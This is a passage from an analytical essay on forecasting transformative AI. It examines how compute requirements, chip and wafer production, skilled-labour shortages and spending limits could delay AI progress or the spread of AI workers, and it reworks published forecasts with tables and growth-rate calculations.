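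All these percentages depend on the median of 1e36 FLOP, which looks high in late 2026. With threefold progress since 2022, the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worth about 8e28 FLOP in 2022 algorithms, less than a ten-millionth of the median. The distribution gives only a 1% chance that a system of that size would be transformative, and Astra's not being transformative is consistent with that. But AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and their agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it would be surprising if transformative AI still required ten million times as much effective compute.

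The ceiling matters less if transformative AI requires less compute. Davidson reran the model with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, for readers who found 1e36 too high, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. In the worked example, a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP gives a 97% chance of transformative AI by 2034 on the present trend. With a tenth of the compute available on that trend, the chance is still 94%.

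Some forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project derives the requirement from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The project's target is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This approach is much easier to check against evidence than a comparison with evolution, but it measures progress towards automated programming, and forecasting from there to AI that transforms society requires separate assumptions.

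### The argument that transformative AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used chip production to argue for much later dates. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had consulted for chip companies, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They considered whether, by 2043, AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. That is a higher bar than transformative AI, which could leave many jobs to people.

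"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that would all have to happen, estimates the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplies those chances to get 0.4%.

One of the ten steps was producing enough chips and power, which they gave a 46% chance. For this estimate, they assumed that AI would do a tenth of the world's work, or about a trillion hours a year, and that each AI worker would need 1e16 to 1e18 FLOP/s. They also assumed that developers would do the equivalent of 1,000 training runs from scratch to cover different jobs. Even with chips 100 times as fast as an H100, running the workers would take 300,000 to 30 million silicon wafers, and training them would take 20,000 to 1 billion.

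They then gave equal odds to seven levels of need. They thought chip makers would almost certainly be able to produce 100,000 wafers, but had a 50% chance of producing 10 million and a 5% chance of producing a billion. The average probability across the seven levels was 51%, which fell to 46% when they included the need for power stations. They mentioned skilled labour only at the top of the scale, writing that an order for a billion AI chips would be delayed for years while the world educated more engineers and technicians.

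Chip makers have already passed some of these levels. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 90% chance to a million wafers over five years, or 200,000 a year. AI chips took about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, twice that rate. Ten million wafers over five years would mean two million a year, about 60% of all the advanced wafers the industry made in 2025. They also gave a 95% chance to 10 gigawatts of power, and the AI chips sold in 2026 alone need about 20 gigawatts.

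The highest estimates of need also look doubtful, because they assume 1,000 separate training runs, whereas developers now train a few general models and sell them for many kinds of work. With one run instead of 1,000, the upper estimate for training falls from a billion wafers to about a million.

Suppose the three lowest levels are certain, the fourth has a 90% chance and the rest stay as they were. The chip and power step rises from 46% to 56%, and the final estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. Even if chip production were certain, the final estimate would be only 0.9%, so the low forecast doesn't depend on a limit to chip production.

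### Testing the other steps

The lowest of the ten probabilities, at 16%, was for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Cotra had badly underestimated the brain's computing power, because a real nerve cell is far more complex than an artificial one and computes even when it doesn't fire. They put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. On that basis, a human-equivalent AI would take 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP to train and have cost at least $250,000 an hour to run on 2023 chips.

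GPT-6 Astra's training run used about a thousandth of the lower figure. The estimate of the compute needed to run a human-equivalent AI fits present AI even less well. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents served its products, which had hundreds of millions of users. If each human-equivalent AI needed 1e20 FLOP/s, that half could have run about nine at a time.

At the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for an H100, $25 pays for ten chips for an hour. OpenAI would use fewer than ten serving chips per task on average if it were running more than 87,000 tasks at once, which it almost certainly is. Many of those tasks are simple questions, and a long piece of expert work uses far more computing. But useful cognitive work plainly doesn't need as much computing as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated for the brain.

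They did allow for this possibility. They reached 16% by giving equal odds to ten levels of computing, from less than 1e16 to more than 1e25 FLOP/s, and combining these with forecasts of chip prices. If only the three lowest levels remain, up to about 1e18 FLOP/s, their figures give 51%.

Another step, which they gave a 40% chance, was that AI would learn jobs faster than people do. They pointed out that a robot chef that refines its technique after each soufflé can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. Even if researchers invented an AI that could learn like a human, they argued, trained AI chemists and lawyers might not appear until 2073. This argument has turned out to be wrong for mathematics and programming, where models reached expert level within a few years, but it remains a serious point about work where practice is slow and hard to simulate, including much of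 the work in a fab.

Robots are harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the world would need about 40 million robots a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months and the supply of precision gears kept up, production would pass that number in 2031. But the robots may not be skilful enough, so their 60% estimate still seems reasonable.

The next table replaces the odds that the evidence has changed. The new figures for algorithms and learning are guesses.

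| Step | Odds in 2023 | Illustrative odds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | 90% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | 80% |
| Running costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 51% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 56% |
| No delay from regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 90% |
| No delay from war | 70% | 70% |
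| No delay from pandemics | 90% | 90% |
| No delay from a depression | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 5% |

The result is about twelve times higher, although the odds for six of the ten steps haven't changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of only 35%. They defended the method by arguing that all ten steps were necessary and that they had estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier ones succeed.

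The last five steps no longer fully meet that standard. On their own, they reduce the chance to 38%, partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any success to come in the final few years before 2043, when even a short delay would miss the deadline. If the technical steps succeed by the early 2030s, there is less time for a war or a depression to interfere, and a delay of several years no longer matters. Halving the period at risk would raise the 38% to about 61%, and the final estimate from 5% to nearly 8%. If AI can transform society through cognitive work alone, the step for robots drops out and the estimate rises to about 13%.

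## Whether near-term scenarios need compute to keep growing fast

A shortage of chip workers could delay transformative AI even while compute is far below any ceiling. AI developers rely on having much more compute each year than the year before, so slower growth would hinder them long before growth stopped.

Slower compute growth would most obviously limit the size of training runs. Researchers would also run fewer experiments, and because they find better algorithms largely by trying ideas out, algorithms would improve more slowly. Companies would have fewer chips for running finished models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this capacity becomes more valuable as AI improves, because more compute then means more AI researchers in the labs and more AI workers across the economy.

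### How much a slowdown delays progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay from a compute slowdown in terms of METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

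Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. After months of adjustment, algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.

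Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. (These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.)

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. On those projections, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that level later, so more of the progress happens after spending growth slows.

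They tested the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger and smaller versions use the same algorithms. A given percentage increase in training compute brought a similar percentage increase in time horizon over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top of that range. When they included the levelling off in the forecast, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and shows this levelling off.

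A bigger weakness is that the model assumes only experiments limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by 45%, compared with 50% without them. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, predicted a milder effect from slower compute growth, because more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the lost compute.

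The proportional rule also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a shortage of chip workers. In the next table, a lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year until the shortage begins, and at the rate shown after that.

| Growth after the shortage begins | Where the rate comes from | Delay to a milestone due one year later | Delay to a milestone due four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold a year | Mentoring model, main case | 2 months | 6 months |
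| 2-fold | Additions only double each year | 4 months | 15 months |
| 1.8-fold | TSMC's staff grow 7% a year | 7 months | 27 months |
| 1.5-fold | The same, with few wafers left to shift to AI | 15 months | 5 years |

A shortage of skilled workers has little effect on AI developments expected soon after it starts, unless it is very severe. The leading labs could also soften its effect on them for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

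### When spending stops rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) expected compute growth to slow sharply for a different reason: developers will run out of money to keep expanding. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would make the largest training system about 160 times faster in four years, or 3.55 times faster each year.

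Computing gets only about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so the rest of the growth in training compute has to come from bigger budgets. Nesov estimated that a leading training system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the last figure was impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, training compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at that slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until around 2050.

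A commenter on the essay, estimating from chip supply instead of budgets, expected growth of 1.56-fold a year after 2028. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would come earlier, in about 2045.

Both rates are close to the 1.5-fold growth in the last row of the table, so a shortage of money and a shortage of chip workers could slow AI to a similar degree. The two effects wouldn't add together, because chipmakers don't need more workers if their customers can't afford more chips.

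Nesov also worried that training on problems with checkable answers might only bring out abilities the model already had. That worry looks much weaker after AI's 2026 results in mathematics, at least for mathematics. His concern about data is harder to dismiss. He calculated that a 4e27 FLOP model with an efficient modern design would ideally train on about 400 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat good text several times, but each repetition helps less. If they run short of useful data, extra chips become less valuable, so a chip shortage matters less.

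Another commenter predicted a lag before slower compute growth affected AI progress, because labs need time to learn how to use much larger systems and can keep finding improvements with the chips they have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, they expected no obvious slowdown in progress until 2031 or 2032. Whitfill and colleagues assume a much shorter lag. If the commenter is right, a labour shortage that reduced chip growth from 2031 might not visibly slow AI progress until 2033 or 2034.

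### What AI 2027 and later forecasts assume

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out the hardware this scenario would need. The next table compares its figures with the estimates and the 2.5-fold trend used earlier.

| | *AI 2027* | Estimate or present trend |
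|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million |
| World's AI chips, end of 2027 | 100 million | About 135 million |
| Leading company's chips, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by September 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 9.4e26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) |

The world has more AI chips than Dean expected, but the largest known training run is about four times smaller than in the scenario. Developers may have done larger runs without publishing their size. If the scenario fails to come true on time, a lack of chips worldwide is unlikely to be the reason.

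The scenario's later models build on earlier ones, and the training runs behind its superintelligent system total about 4e28 FLOP. This is roughly 40 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's run, but only one 25-millionth of 1e36 FLOP.

A shortage of chip workers couldn't affect chip output soon enough to change this scenario. Almost every chip in use at the end of 2027 will come from a fab that already exists or is nearly finished. An engineer who starts work in January 2027 will typically become competent around 2030, and a fab started that year will open between 2030 and 2032. Training more or fewer workers in 2027 would therefore change chip output mostly after 2030.

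Dean didn't assume fast growth would continue after 2027 either. He expected a wafer shortage to cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, slightly slower than in the case where TSMC's staff grow by 7% a year. Wafers ran short in 2026, earlier than Dean expected, but total compute has stayed ahead of his forecast.

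The project's later forecasts depend more on compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of a lab's best programmers much faster and in many copies. About a year of the delay came from slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, and about another year came from including the compute needed for experiments, which the earlier model had left out.

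The project has since moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, changed his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The update also introduced a simple forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed in mid-2026, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would therefore arrive in spring 2028, before any change in recruitment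 in 2027 could have much effect on chips.

Some forecasts extend into the years when a labour shortage could slow compute growth. One is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If a shortage slowed compute growth in 2031, a milestone expected in 2032 would arrive two to 15 months late under the proportional rule.

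That delay is small compared with the disagreements about other inputs. According to METR's article, one setting in the AI Futures Model, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Can AI keep improving on a fixed number of chips?

If AI could improve itself through software alone, slower chip growth would matter much less. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. The main dispute is whether extra automated researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

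An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues gives a way to estimate this. It replaces experimental compute in the second equation with a mix of compute and researchers:

E^(1−α) × L^α

L is the number of researchers, and α is how important they are compared with experiments. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an α of about 0.67 and a λ/β of about 0.95.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that L grows in step with A. Progress then accelerates only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. With these figures it is 0.64, so algorithms keep improving but more and more slowly. Even if experiments used no compute, it would be 0.95, still just below 1.

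Automated research could still be very powerful if the supply of chips kept growing. With the same figures, each doubling of compute would eventually bring 2.6 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, compared with about one when human staff grow in step with compute. But the pace of algorithmic progress would remain proportional to the growth of compute, so a chip shortage would reduce each year's progress by more than it does today.

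This calculation counts AI researchers but leaves out how good they become. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on "research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments and learning from them. A lab whose AI chooses better experiments gets more from the same chips. In 38% of simulations in the project's December 2025 model, improvements in taste alone were enough to make research speed up faster and faster.

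In the median case, however, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. Some simulated intelligence explosions stalled and needed more compute to reach superintelligence. The mid-2026 update further lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress by including the time needed to retrain models with each improvement.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a different obstacle. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work without duplicating it, and some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

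Better tools for coordinating AI agents would raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, an explosion can happen. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and it may not happen at all if they can support only steady growth. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents to see when extra agents stop helping, but nobody has measured this well.

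Trammell's argument makes a chip shortage somewhat less important, because more chips won't much help a lab that can't coordinate the AI researchers it already has. Faster chips would still help by shortening experiments that have to run in sequence, but making chips faster depends more on chip designers and new manufacturing processes than on the number of fabs.

Forecasts of deliberate slowdowns also suggest how much compute matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters at once. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

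A labour shortage would act much more gradually than the cap. If yearly additions of compute doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, they would take more than six years to fall as far below trend as research compute does with the cap in place.

Experiments seem to matter more than the timing of any one large training run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training a new model, while other research continues. It estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. These estimates come from the same forecasting group and share many assumptions, so they don't independently confirm the group's view of experiments.

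Observers are sharply divided over whether automating AI research would lead to rapid acceleration, a question experts discussed at a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Evidence from the labs is mixed. In Anthropic's staff surveys, cited in the mid-2026 update, the estimated coding speedup rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found speedups of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

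Faster coding may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because programmers may still have to wait for experiments. Google DeepMind's experience fits this explanation. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

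Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account the following month, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The accounts may cover different periods, and AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making the overall trend steeper. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

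Google DeepMind's October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark because it includes measurements of the lab's progress. The report suggests that compute was still an important limit on research in 2026, even though AI wrote most of the code. But a few months of faster progress at other labs could be the start of a change too recent to show up in a long-term trend.

### If transformative AI has not arrived by the early 2030s

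Labour could matter much more in the early 2030s. By then, recruitment decisions from 2027 would affect chip output, and AI companies would already have taken much of the wafer supply they could divert from phones and computers.

The absence of transformative AI would itself suggest that the training requirement is high, or that better algorithms can't quickly make up for a lack of hardware. In either case, further progress would depend more on chips than most near-term scenarios assume.

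On the present trend, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 3.4 years. If a shortage of chip workers limited compute growth to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take about 4.6 years.

| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Time for a thousandfold increase |
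|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | Threefold, unaffected by the shortage | 4.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | Slows in proportion to compute | 7.7 years |

A forecaster who expected transformative AI soon after 2031 might therefore have to add several years to that forecast. The case for the delay is strongest if AI keeps becoming more profitable but can't replace chip engineers. Companies would then have the money for many more chips, with too few people to make them.

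If AI disappointed investors instead, spending would fall and money would be the tighter limit, as Nesov expected.

A slower build-up of chips could also make transformative AI arrive less abruptly. Kokotajlo suspects that if AI takes longer to arrive, its abilities could increase extremely fast once it does, because so much compute will have accumulated. If yearly additions of compute followed the trend until 2030 and then grew only 1.5-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2034 would be about a fifth of what the trend implies. AI systems doing research would then have far fewer chips to use when they became good enough to replace people.

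### How quickly AI workers could spread

A shortage of skilled workers that came too late to delay transformative AI could still slow its effects on the economy. Companies would need chips to run AI workers as well as to train them, and the number of AI workers each chip can run could vary enormously.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 400,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027 to run 300,000 AI researchers at roughly 20 times human thinking speed. That is equivalent to 15 human-speed researchers per H100-equivalent, on chips designed for running models. Much less efficient AI could still be affordable. If one human-speed researcher needed ten H100s, it would cost about $25 an hour to run.

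Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, when the world would have 350 million H100-equivalents on the present trend. If half of them ran AI workers, and each worker needed ten, 17.5 million AI workers could run at once. Working day and night, they would provide as many hours as about 77 million full-time employees. Matching the hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers would take about 45 times as many AI workers.

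| Growth in compute | Years to match the world's workforce | If AI workers also become three times cheaper to run each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 2-fold | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 9.4 | 2.5 |

A severe labour shortage from the start would more than double the wait if the cost of running AI workers stayed the same. It would add only about seven months if that cost fell by two-thirds each year. That rate is based on progress in training algorithms and might not apply to running models.

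At the efficiency *AI 2027* assumes, the same chips could match the thinking hours of more than three times the world's workforce in 2028. A shortage of chip workers would then hardly slow the spread of AI through office work. Automating physical jobs would still require capable robots, and many companies would need time to reorganise around AI.
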